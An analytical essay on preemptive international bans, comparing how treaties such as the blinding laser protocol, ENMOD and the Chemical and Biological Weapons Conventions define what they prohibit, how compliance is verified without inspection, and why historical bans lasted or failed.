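When the campaign began, nobody had reported a fully autonomous weapon hunting people. By 2021, Fortune (2021) was citing reports that Azerbaijan had used autonomous munitions against Armenia and that Israel had deployed autonomous guns. Blanchard now calls the weapons "a battlefield reality" and says they cause daily casualties in Ukraine, and Løvold refers to reports of civilian deaths there. Campaigners told the Associated Press that drones able to choose their own targets had been used "in some instances", but not widely.

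Such reports are hard to check. The wreckage from a strike may not show whether a person approved the attack. Armies also have reasons to exaggerate what their drones can do and to keep quiet about a lack of human control.

A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would come decades too late to be preemptive, because militaries have long had systems like the Harpy and the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles. The narrower ban on weapons that target people could still be preemptive in the loosest sense, as the 1977 convention on environmental warfare was after the American rainmaking flights. Campaigners can also point to battlefield evidence of actual victims, which opponents of an unbuilt weapon lack.

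That position may not last until the CCW's next decision. If its members adopted a protocol at the end of 2028 and the protocol took as long to enter into force as the laser protocol did, it would begin to bind states in the second half of 2031.

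## How the bans defined what they prohibit

States have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without fully agreeing on what one is. The negotiators of earlier bans faced the same problem and used five different criteria to define what they prohibited: a place, the purpose a device was designed for, the size of its effect, the user's aim, or a moral condition. The choice of criterion determines which activities are illegal and what an accuser has to prove. Some bans combine criteria. ENMOD, for example, covers only hostile acts, but its distinctive feature is its damage threshold.

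### Five kinds of line

A ban that applies only in a certain place leaves the same weapon legal just outside the boundary. A missile may carry a warhead through space without entering orbit, and a state may put a nuclear launcher on the seabed 11 miles from its own coast. The ban can also cover harmless activities inside the boundary. A nuclear explosive kept in orbit to deflect asteroids would probably be illegal, because nobody could tell it from a weapon. Violations are fairly easy to prove where the ban covers every weapon, as in Antarctica. In orbit and on the seabed, where only some weapons are banned, an accuser also has to show what an object contains.

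The laser protocol bans lasers designed to blind, so it permits a device that blinds people if its makers built it for something else. It rarely covers anything by mistake, since few people have an innocent reason to design a blinding weapon. But an army that built a laser both to jam gunsights and to blind soldiers could not legally use it even on the gunsights.

Lawyers were choosing between defining banned weapons by their design and by their effect long before lasers existed, according to *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015). In 1874 a conference in Brussels condemned weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", which suggests deliberate design. The English translation of the 1899 Hague rules instead uses "of a nature to cause", which suggests that a weapon's normal effect matters, whatever its makers intended. Watts could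 not find a reason for the change.

ENMOD permits hostile weather modification if the effects are small enough, and its negotiators did not settle whether to add up the effects of many small operations. When the effects are larger, it can prohibit the milder of two attacks. For example, it would probably prohibit washing away a bridge with a large artificial storm, even though bombing the same bridge could be legal. Effects are also hard to judge until an attack has happened, so a ban defined by effects does little to settle whether a state may build something.

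Under the Oviedo Convention, an intervention that changes descendants' DNA is illegal only if it was meant to do so. This rule exempts chemotherapy, but it still prohibits such changes when parents only want to keep a disease out of their family. The rule also encourages people to describe their aims differently, as the British government did when it denied that mitochondrial donation was genetic modification.

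The UN declaration on cloning calls on states to prohibit cloning "inasmuch as" it offends human dignity, so what it permits depends on who reads it. The older rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering has the same weakness, although it binds every state. At a 1974 meeting in Lucerne on new limits on weapons, some experts disliked the phrase "unnecessary suffering" because they thought all suffering in war was unnecessary, which would mean the rule covered every weapon.

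### Which stages the bans cover

A definition must also specify the stage at which an activity becomes illegal. In the table, "yes" means that a ban covers a stage, whether or not the ban is legally binding. A dash marks technologies for which deployment and use are the same act. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not preemptive but is included for comparison.

| Ban | Research | Development | Possession | Transfer | Deployment | Use |
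|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, in Antarctica | No | Weapons tests | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty, in orbit | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Seabed Treaty, beyond 12 miles | No | Test structures | No | Help with a breach | Yes | No |
| ENMOD | No | No | No | Help with a breach | No | Above the threshold |
| Laser protocol | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Oviedo Convention, heritable editing | Clinical trials | No | No | No | – | Yes |
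| UN cloning declaration | Disputed | No | No | No | – | Yes |
| Geoengineering decision, 2010 | Beyond small studies | No | No | No | – | Until conditions are met |
| Gene drive decision, 2018 | Field trials, unless conditions are met | No | No | No | – | Unless conditions are met |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Almost all the preemptive bans cover only the late stages between a technology's design and its use. A state can design, build and store a prohibited weapon without breaking any of the weapons bans in the table except the last. In Vienna, the main reason for not banning production was that such a ban would be difficult to verify.

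The same delegates did agree to ban transfers, though only in the last days of the talks. Austria argued that a party might otherwise sell the lasers to a state outside the protocol, which could then legally use them. According to Doswald-Beck, several delegations thought the talks were already difficult enough, but they asked their capitals for new instructions and accepted the clause.

### The general purpose criterion

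The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from a much broader definition. Its preamble (reproduced on the Swedish legal site Lagen.nu) calls for a complete ban on everything from development to use. But many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses. Chlorine, for example, was a weapon in the First World War, and waterworks use it to kill bacteria.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Every toxic chemical, and every chemical used to make one, is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research. The types and quantities must also be consistent with the purpose, so an accuser can cite the type or size of a stockpile as evidence. For example, a government would struggle to justify a hundred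 tonnes of nerve agent as medical research.

This rule reverses the usual method, in which negotiators list what they want to ban and everything else stays legal. *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (1994), an editorial in a bulletin edited by the chemical weapons specialists Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson, points out that the rule covers even chemicals that nobody has discovered yet. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which was not on any of the convention's lists of specially controlled chemicals. It still counted as a chemical weapon because of its purpose. The parties added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

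The convention adds a test of design for hardware. A Hong Kong Legislative Council paper on putting the convention into local law summarises it as covering munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm through toxic chemicals. The design test makes an empty gas shell illegal, and the purpose test makes an ordinary cylinder of chlorine a weapon if someone intends to drop it on a town.

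The weak point is the list of permitted purposes, which includes "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The convention defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, but not law enforcement. The 1994 editorial warned that a state could develop and stockpile new disabling chemicals, claim they were for the police, and not even have to disclose their names. It blamed the unclear wording on a few governments that wanted to protect such chemicals, one government that executed prisoners with toxic chemicals, and an August 1992 deadline that left no time for clarification.

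A separate article of the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits riot control agents as a method of warfare. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that the general purpose criterion still applies to these agents, because they all meet the convention's definition of a toxic chemical. That is a better reading of the text than treating the separate article as an exception to the criterion, but it doesn't explain what counts as law enforcement.

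### One laser under every rule

The differences are easiest to see with a single weapon. South Korea began deploying an anti-drone laser of about 20 kilowatts in December 2024. It has a range of two to three kilometres and costs $1.45 per shot, according to *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* (Lieber Institute, 2025) by William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in Britain's Royal Air Force.

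The 20-kilowatt laser is meant to burn drones, but it could easily blind someone. Suppose the beam misses and is a metre wide when it reaches a person at night, whose pupils are seven millimetres wide. Ignoring losses in the air, about one watt would enter the eye (20,000 watts × 0.007²), which is 200 times the output of a five-milliwatt laser pointer. Suppose also that the laser's owner has accepted every ban, though South Korea has not.

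Some bans apply only in a particular place. A laser weapon that is legal almost everywhere could not legally be tested in Antarctica or on the Moon. It could legally be put into orbit, because it is not a weapon of mass destruction. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that some analysts read the treaty's references to peaceful purposes as a ban on all weapons in space, but the major space powers do not act on that reading. In Antarctica, an accuser would need to show that the device was a weapon and not one of the lasers that scientists use to study the atmosphere.

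The anti-drone laser is legal under Article 1 of the laser protocol, which bans only lasers designed to blind, and Boothby thinks it most unlikely that weapons of this kind are. An accuser would need to show that blinding was one of the intended functions. This was easy with Norinco's laser because the company advertised that function in a 1995 sales leaflet. Otherwise, the best evidence would be the technical description and test results that Boothby says a government needs for its own legal review, but the accused government holds those. The weapon itself might contain clues, such as a power setting too low to damage a drone or software that tracks people.

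An accuser would have an easier case under Article 2, which requires precautions against blinding people by accident. These weapons usually point upwards, so Boothby expects them to endanger few eyes in normal use. But he wants governments to work out the distance at which the beam can damage an aircraft, and to warn pilots. If a beam injured a crew and nobody had closed the airspace or issued a warning, that would be good evidence of a breach.

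ENMOD does not cover laser weapons because they do not manipulate natural processes. A laser rule that copied ENMOD's threshold for the size of the effect would permit the weapon until someone was hurt. A single victim might then be enough for a breach, because permanent blindness outlasts the season or so that ENMOD counts as "long-lasting". The accuser would need medical records and proof that the particular laser caused the injury. That proof was missing in the case of the American soldier injured in the Gulf War.

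A ban can depend on intent. The crew may legally aim the laser at drones but not at someone's eyes. The best proof of a violation would be orders or recordings from the targeting system. A pattern of injuries could also be persuasive, for example if several snipers lost their sight on a day when no drones were flying. When some delegates in Vienna objected that intent is hard to prove, the chairman and the ICRC replied that domestic criminal law and the law of war already require such proof.

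If a ban on laser weapons depended on a moral condition such as human dignity, as the cloning declaration does, a government that used a laser to protect a city from drones would argue that this serves human dignity. Another could answer that any weapon likely to blind people violates it. They might agree on every fact, so more evidence would not settle the dispute. Somebody would need the authority to decide, and the cloning declaration gives nobody that authority.

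A rule modelled on the general purpose criterion would prohibit every laser able to blind people, except for permitted purposes. Shooting down drones would surely be one of them. An army that claimed this purpose could own only lasers of a type and number suited to air defence. If it issued hundreds of portable lasers to infantry units that had no equipment for tracking drones, an accuser could point to the mismatch without having to prove what the army intended. Of these rules, this one would give an accuser the most evidence before anyone was blinded.

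### Narrow lines and broad lines

The laser negotiations show how a ban gains supporters as it gets narrower. States had rejected a Swedish proposal when they drew up the original CCW, partly because they feared it would restrict other military lasers, Watts reports. In 1994 Sweden proposed to ban using lasers against people with "the intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight. The words "expected result" could have covered a soldier who used a rangefinder knowing the risk. The ICRC's draft was broader and did not depend on intention. Twelve of the 13 countries that spoke supported a ban on using lasers to blind, but many wanted wording that protected rangefinders and target designators.

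The United States accepted a ban once the Pentagon had written a narrower definition of its own. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change in 1995 but complained that the wording seemed chosen to let every existing American laser programme continue. Watts also credits the exemption for other lasers with helping the protocol succeed.

States sometimes restrain themselves more than a narrow text requires. The Pentagon cancelled LCMS, a rifle-mounted laser that the protocol's wording arguably allowed, and in 1996 Doswald-Beck concluded that states were following the protocol's general intent rather than its exact terms. That conclusion was optimistic, since it rested on only a few months of practice. The laser guns that the Chinese army displayed in 2015, supposedly for use against night-vision equipment, fit the protocol's exemption for optics much better than its general intent.

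Broader definitions affect people who have no interest in doing what the sponsors want to prevent. The proposed treaty against all human cloning would have affected stem-cell research, and Britain said it would never join. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a definition of geoengineering that could include planting forests, probably because the decision was not binding. The Antarctic Treaty's broad ban on military measures was acceptable because it applied only south of latitude 60°S.

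The Chemical Weapons Convention is the main exception, because it is both broad and binding. Its exemptions gave the chemical industry a reason to support or at least tolerate it. But the negotiations took more than a decade, while the delegates who negotiated the blinding laser ban had four half-days. The exemption for law enforcement also became a loophole.

### What the negotiators knew, and what they could repair

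Ignorance of the technology caused fewer problems than one might expect. The delegates negotiating the ban on blinding lasers had the results of four expert meetings. They knew that their measure of blindness suited laser injuries poorly, but kept it because no other measure was internationally recognized. Nobody in Vienna proposed describing the weapon in technical terms, which the ICRC thought would be extremely difficult and would delay the protocol considerably.

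Avoiding technical detail probably made the bans easier to write and to apply to new techniques. The Oviedo Convention does not mention any method of changing DNA, so it applied to CRISPR without amendment. Its cloning protocol is more technical. It defines "genetically identical" people as those who share the same set of genes in the cell nucleus, so someone could argue that a clone with one edited gene falls outside it. ENMOD's negotiators knew the least about their subject, and their examples included artificial earthquakes and tsunamis. They could still write a usable rule because it depends on the damage, not on how a state causes it.

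Later repairs to the definitions have depended heavily on how easily states could call a meeting. Under the CCW, a single party could demand a review conference if ten years had passed without one. France used this clause to call the conference that produced the laser protocol. ENMOD requires only its first review conference. If ten years then pass without another, the Secretary-General asks the parties whether they want one, and ten must agree. According to UNODA, the 1992 conference asked him to do this if nobody had called a new conference by 2002, but the attempt in 2013 did not get enough support. At the ENMOD conferences that were held, some parties tried again to clarify or remove the threshold but could not get consensus.

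The laser conference's final declaration suggested that a later meeting might reconsider the definition of blindness to take account of lost field of vision, but the parties have never changed the definition. By contrast, the Oviedo parties issued a clarification on embryos in 2022, though it is not binding.

In October 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a disabling gas related to the painkiller fentanyl, which killed more than 120 hostages. Russia could defend this under the Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for law enforcement, which the 1994 editorial had warned about. The parties did not fix this problem until December 2021, when they decided that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is not a permitted form of law enforcement. Russia opposed the decision but could not block it, because the convention allows a vote when consensus fails.

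## Compliance without inspection

The Antarctic Treaty is the only preemptive ban that has led states to inspect one another. Under the others, governments monitor one another from a distance or trust one another to comply, and very few breaches are known. That could mean that states comply or that they hide violations well. The Soviet Union violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which also has no inspectors, for 17 years after it took effect.

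### Why a state might comply anyway

The simplest reason to comply is that the banned activity offers little benefit. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) finds that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, but does not treat this as a full explanation. Gas, for example, forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim, yet most armies have given it up.

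Fear of retaliation in kind explains more of the restraint in wartime. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas in its camps but did not use gas against armies that could retaliate with their own. The same fear should discourage blinding lasers and nuclear explosions in orbit, since every major military depends on its satellites and its soldiers' sight. It does not protect people who cannot retaliate, such as the Syrians whom Bashar al-Assad's forces gassed. It is also irrelevant to human cloning, which no government would threaten in return. Fear of retaliation discourages the use of weapons much more than it discourages secret preparation, because rivals cannot respond to a stockpile they don't know about.

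Satellites and other national technical means can replace inspectors when a violation is large and distinctive, such as a new missile silo. Satellite images cannot distinguish a vaccine factory from a germ weapons factory, or show what a fertility clinic does with an embryo.

Domestic law and military doctrine make a ban harder to break, because a violation then requires the help of many officials, some of whom may refuse or reveal it. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, the army destroyed its stocks in front of journalists, and the government began turning laboratories over to cancer research. Restarting the programme would have meant finding new buildings and funding. This safeguard is much weaker in a state where nobody outside the military can question what the military does.

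Reputation and stigma work best on people who need customers, grants or the respect of colleagues. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that reputation and stigma restrain armies during war, when fear of reprisal matters more. Like retaliation, they work only if someone discovers the violation.

### Coe and Vaynman's two thresholds

States could guard against secret cheating by opening their territory to inspectors, but they rarely do, even though an arms race costs both sides money and often leaves them no safer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors learn too much, since a team that checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

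A workable agreement therefore needs a level of inspection that falls between two thresholds. The transparency threshold is the lowest chance of detection at which cheating is no longer worthwhile. It is higher if a state could build the weapon quickly or would gain a great deal from it. The security threshold is the highest level of openness at which the inspecting side would still rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building weapons of its own. If the transparency threshold is higher than the security threshold, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

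A simplified version of their formula, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. Suppose a year of secret work costs a state 1 unit and has a 10 percent chance of producing the weapon. Compared with being caught, the state would be 50 units better off with the weapon and 10 units better off honouring the agreement.

- **The gain from cheating** is 0.10 × 50 − 1, or 4 units.
- **The loss** is the 10 units the agreement was worth, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state which succeeds will reveal the weapon to win concessions. If monitors catch unfinished work with probability *p*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.10 + 0.90*p*).
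- **The transparency threshold** is the value of *p* at which the loss equals the gain, which is about 33 percent.

Suppose that any inspections able to catch more than 45 percent of violations would expose the state to attack. Inspections that catch between 33 and 45 percent would then satisfy both sides. If better technology raises the chance of success from 10 to 15 percent a year, the gain from cheating rises to 6.5 units and the transparency threshold to about 59 percent. That exceeds the 45 percent security threshold, so no agreement is workable, even though both governments would prefer one to an arms race.

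Coe and Vaynman discuss Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction. They reached no agreement on armies and air forces. France insisted on inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have shown how weak its forces were.

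Negotiators can sometimes reconcile the thresholds. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty provided for more limited inspections. As missiles left a Soviet factory, a sensor could identify banned ones without revealing the details of permitted ones.

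Other scholars have blamed domestic politics for the scarcity of arms control agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians quarrel over them mainly because adequate inspection is so risky. Their explanation fits the missile talks well, though three groups of cases cannot show how often it holds.

The theory applies less well to most preemptive bans, because it leaves out states that would not build the weapon even without an agreement. States that gave up artificial earthquakes or missiles on the seabed were close to that position. Their transparency threshold was near zero, so the lack of inspectors hardly mattered.

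### Why an old ban needs more monitoring

The same calculation shows why states can accept an unverified ban on something nobody has built. If a year of secret work had only a 2 percent chance of success, the expected gain from cheating in the example would be zero (0.02 × 50 − 1), and the ban would need no monitoring. An untried technology usually takes years of testing, which other governments may notice, and few countries have the money and expertise to try.

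As a technology spreads, developing it becomes cheaper and more likely to succeed, and more states need monitoring. Civilian versions make violations harder to recognise. Coe and Vaynman point out that a warship is much easier to limit without inspections than a cyber weapon of similar power, because the ship is large and does not look like anything civilian. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to restrain a rival's military technology without giving up the technology's civilian uses.

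Hidden violations matter more under a total ban. If two countries each have a hundred nuclear weapons, one extra hidden weapon changes little, but if both are supposed to have none, a single hidden weapon could be decisive. Preemptive bans nearly always set the limit at zero, so they are easiest to trust when they are new and harder to trust later unless monitoring improves.

Monitoring sometimes improves. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count silos. Heritable genome editing, however, has become harder to monitor. Since states signed the Oviedo Convention, it has come within reach of many laboratories, and their equipment would look much like that of any other genetics laboratory.

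### The Biological Weapons Convention

The main counterexample to trust without inspection is the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring biological weapons. The convention covers germs "whatever their origin or method of production", so it was preemptive for genetically engineered ones, which nobody had made in 1972. It was not preemptive for germ warfare as a whole, because several states had already built biological weapons.

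Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention, and its draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, as under the seabed treaty and ENMOD, but Moscow has a veto there.

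At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leaders approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics, which Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed for decades. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing programme, which had made so little progress that some commanders wanted to close it. Colleagues remembered Ovchinnikov saying that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but most of the weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the key figure.

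Soviet officials also distrusted the American renunciation. The health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet scientists that the American programme was continuing and that they had to keep up. Without agreed inspections, the United States had no accepted way to prove that it was complying.

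American intelligence had made this worse. Until mid-1971 the FBI and the army used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggests that these reports led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax. Leitenberg later concluded that the reports did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true, since a government that had already decided to cheat might still have based the amount of anthrax it made on what it thought its rival had.

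The programme comprised 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Much of it operated under Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make medicines. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites an estimate of about 70,000 workers from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives 25,000 to 32,000.

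By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents and the means to deliver them. According to Leitenberg, seven or eight reserve factories could have begun making thousands of tons within a year of an order. Scientists had developed plague bacteria that resisted several antibiotics, but the stockpiles held only older strains. The known delivery systems were aircraft that could not reach the United States beyond Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

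Slides from the University of Maryland (2019) describe how layered cover stories helped so many people keep the secret. Outsiders heard that an institute did civilian research. People who were trusted more heard that it was working on defences against germ warfare, which the convention allows. Only the few with the highest clearance were officially told the truth. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 staff, 30 people had that clearance. Others could guess the truth, but they had little evidence to show a foreign government.

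### Exposure and admission

The first strong sign of a violation came in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and sent an official to Geneva and the United States in the late 1980s to repeat the story. When the Carter and Reagan administrations protested, Soviet diplomats accused them of damaging the Biological Weapons Convention. Western governments had no right to inspect the plant, so they could not establish the cause of the outbreak.

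In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The programme he described was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

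London and Washington kept their protests private, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while he was losing control of the country. Stigma therefore had little effect even after the two governments knew about the Soviet treaty violation. Both had interests in the Soviet Union that mattered more to them than punishing the violation, and other governments that catch a powerful state cheating will often be in the same position.

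Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered its end that April. More defectors reported that work was continuing. In September Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit its military laboratories, but it obstructed the talks on access until they collapsed in 1996. Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme but never did. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials again claimed that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. Three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014, and the US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

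Governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections in 1995, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said inspections would endanger secret defensive research and companies' trade secrets, and still might not catch a determined cheat. This is close to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Because fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, inspectors would have to look very closely, which is what drug companies and military laboratories feared. Leitenberg blames Washington for destroying the chance of verification, but the draft would have had to be much more intrusive to expose the Soviet deception.

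The Soviet case also weakens the assumption that a weapon one side finds useless will not tempt the other. American officials gave up biological weapons partly because they saw little military use for them, but Soviet generals expanded their programme at almost the same time. Moscow then kept its germ weapons secret for years after they were ready, which weakens Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a state that cheats successfully will reveal its weapon to gain leverage. A state that hides its success runs less risk of punishment, so monitoring may have to be even better than their formula suggests.

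### How little silence can prove

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 states accept an unverified ban and 30 of them secretly cheat. If each violation has a 20 percent chance of becoming public, 6 of the 30 are exposed and 24 are not. Among the 94 states with no evidence against them, 24 are still cheating, or about 26 percent. An observer who initially thought a given state had a 30 percent chance of cheating would therefore lower that estimate only to about 26 percent if no evidence emerged.

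If violations have a 90 percent chance of becoming public, only 3 of the 30 cheating states escape notice. They make up about 4 percent of the 73 states with no known violations, so a clean public record is now good evidence of compliance.

An observer who thinks cheating would bring little benefit can start at 5 percent and also reach about 4 percent, even with poor detection. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the judgement about motive. This is true of many preemptive bans, and the Soviet programme shows how badly such a judgement can go wrong.

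A cover story that works one year will probably work the next, so each further year without signs of cheating adds less evidence of compliance than it would if the chances of exposure were independent. With an independent 20 percent chance of exposure each year, 17 years without signs of cheating would reduce the estimated probability of cheating from 30 percent to about 1 percent. In the 17 years between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection, the Sverdlovsk leak was the only major clue to the Soviet programme that reached the public.

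Discovering a warhead in orbit would depend mostly on intelligence gathered before launch, such as the reports about Sputnik-S, if they are accurate. The starting estimate of the probability of a violation should be higher than it once was, because Starlink has given states a new reason to want such a weapon, and a lack of reported violations would do little to lower it.

For blinding lasers, how much the absence of reports tells us depends on the type of violation. If an army blinded many enemy soldiers, doctors would see a cluster of unusual eye injuries, and the victims' government would have strong reason to publicise them. The 90 percent case reasonably models this, so the absence of reports is fairly strong evidence against widespread use. A secret sale of a few laser guns, like the one China may have made to North Korea, is closer to the 20 percent case.

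A cloned child would look like any other, and only a DNA comparison with the person who supplied the cell would show that the child was a clone. Doctors who wanted fame would announce the birth, so silence is strong evidence that they haven't cloned a child, but much weaker evidence that no clinic has done so privately for a rich client. Such a clinic would now need dozens of surrogate mothers, any of whom might talk, but with a more reliable method it might need only one.

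## Why states agreed, and why some bans lasted

A state that could gain little by cheating has less reason to refuse a ban or to break one. The bans of 1868 and 1899 are the best place to start because more than a century of practice shows which parts armies followed and which they abandoned.

### Exploding bullets, 1868

In 1863 Russian engineers developed a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, so that infantry could blow up ammunition wagons. Four years later they changed it to explode in soft tissue too. Other European armies had similar bullets. A British officer, Major Fosbery, had one that helped soldiers judge distances in steep mountains, and he noted that firing it at the enemy had a "strong moral effect".

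In 1868 Tsar Alexander II wrote to other governments to propose a ban. He hoped to settle the matter by letter, but Prussia wanted a conference on new weapons in general. Sixteen states sent delegates to St Petersburg, including every major military power except Spain, according to *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026). Britain and France resisted a broad rule. The British argued that regulation would hold back weapons development and that it was unwise to regulate inventions nobody could foresee. The Swedish delegation agreed that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science".

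The delegates therefore banned no new weapons except exploding or incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The weight was an arbitrary line between rifle bullets and artillery shells. A shell could disable many soldiers at once, but an exploding bullet hit one man, whom an ordinary bullet would have disabled anyway.

The preamble gave a humanitarian reason, condemning weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men". Russia also had practical reasons. Its delegates warned that an arms race would be very expensive. According to Watts, the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven once saw no self-interest in the proposal but later decided that Russia had feared for its own troops. The ban applied only to wars among its parties, so European armies could still use the bullets in their colonies.

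Armies have since dropped part of the rule. They routinely fire grenades, heavy machine-gun rounds and 20-millimetre cannon shells that explode and weigh less than 400 grams. Governments say the machine-gun rounds are for use against vehicles and equipment. The Red Cross holds that using exploding bullets against people breaks customary law, while the United States accepts only a ban on projectiles designed to explode inside the body.

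Watts reports that lawyers widely regard the declaration as obsolete. Scharre and Lamberth think states have kept to its spirit, and Trobec argues that its core is intact. They disagree mainly about what it means for the declaration to survive. Armies stopped following the part of the rule that would have denied them useful weapons, but kept following the part that restricted them little.

### Balloons, gas and expanding bullets, 1899

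At The Hague in 1899, states adopted declarations against three new weapons: bombs dropped from balloons, shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas, and bullets that expand in the body.

Delegates banned bombing from balloons because they worried that it would hit undefended towns indiscriminately. Suffering was a minor concern, since a bomb causes no more of it than a shell. The delegates did not know what aircraft would become, so they limited the ban to five years. France, Germany, Italy and Russia ratified it, but Britain, which relied on better equipment to make up for its small army, refused to.

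By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the two sides had switched positions. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed extending the ban. Britain now feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy, so it supported the extension. The conference renewed the ban until the end of a third peace conference, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal. The First World War prevented the third conference, so the declaration is technically still in force among the states that accepted it.

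The delegates of 1907 also agreed on a weaker rule against attacking undefended towns "by whatever means". It did not restrain governments for long. In the first weeks of the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège, in Belgium, and killed nine civilians. Germany later carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, killing about 1,400 people. Lawyers drafted stricter rules in 1923, but governments never formally adopted them. In 1932 the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but other governments objected, partly because civil aircraft could replace them. States did not agree on detailed rules for bombing targets on land until 1977.

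The gas declaration covered only shells and other projectiles. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Germany said this was legal because it had fired no projectiles, although it had already tried gas shells twice. Britain used chlorine a few months later.

The ban on expanding bullets lasted best, even though the bullets work well. Police forces prefer them because they are more likely to stop an attacker and less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Britain, which made them at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, argued that it needed them in colonial wars, and the United States took its side. Other delegations favored the ban partly because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain. Britain joined in 1907, when it was worried about its reputation. The United States never did, but its forces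 use expanding bullets only in narrow circumstances, such as hostage rescues.

### Two theories of why weapons bans succeed

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban's success depends on how much states want it and how feasible it is. Governments weigh a weapon's military value, which counts most, against its horribleness, meaning the injuries it causes, its danger to civilians, and the instability it could create. A ban is feasible if the rule is clear, armies can follow it in battle, states can tell whether their rivals comply, and only a few states need to take part.

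A rule is hard to maintain when armed forces cannot follow it safely, as happened with submarines in the First World War. The law required a warship to warn a merchant ship and provide for its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shoot, and it had no room for survivors. German captains mostly obeyed at first, but Britain armed its merchant ships, and by January 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning.

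From cases like this, Scharre and Lamberth conclude that simple, complete bans work better than rules about how to use a weapon. They suggest that complete bans on submarines and aircraft might have worked, but the balloon declaration was a complete ban and still failed. When Britain proposed abolishing submarines in 1922, France and others refused. A complete ban may be easier to obey, but governments are less willing to accept one when the weapon is useful.

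Watts looks instead for traits that make a weapon "regulation-tolerant" or "regulation-resistant". Weapons are harder to regulate if they are effective, already in wide service, or likely to upset the balance of power. They are easier to regulate if the public finds them repellent or if they cause wounds that field hospitals cannot treat, such as those from plastic fragments that X-rays miss. He finds a mixed record for novelty, since states accepted early limits on gas and aerial bombing but resisted them on submarines and nuclear weapons.

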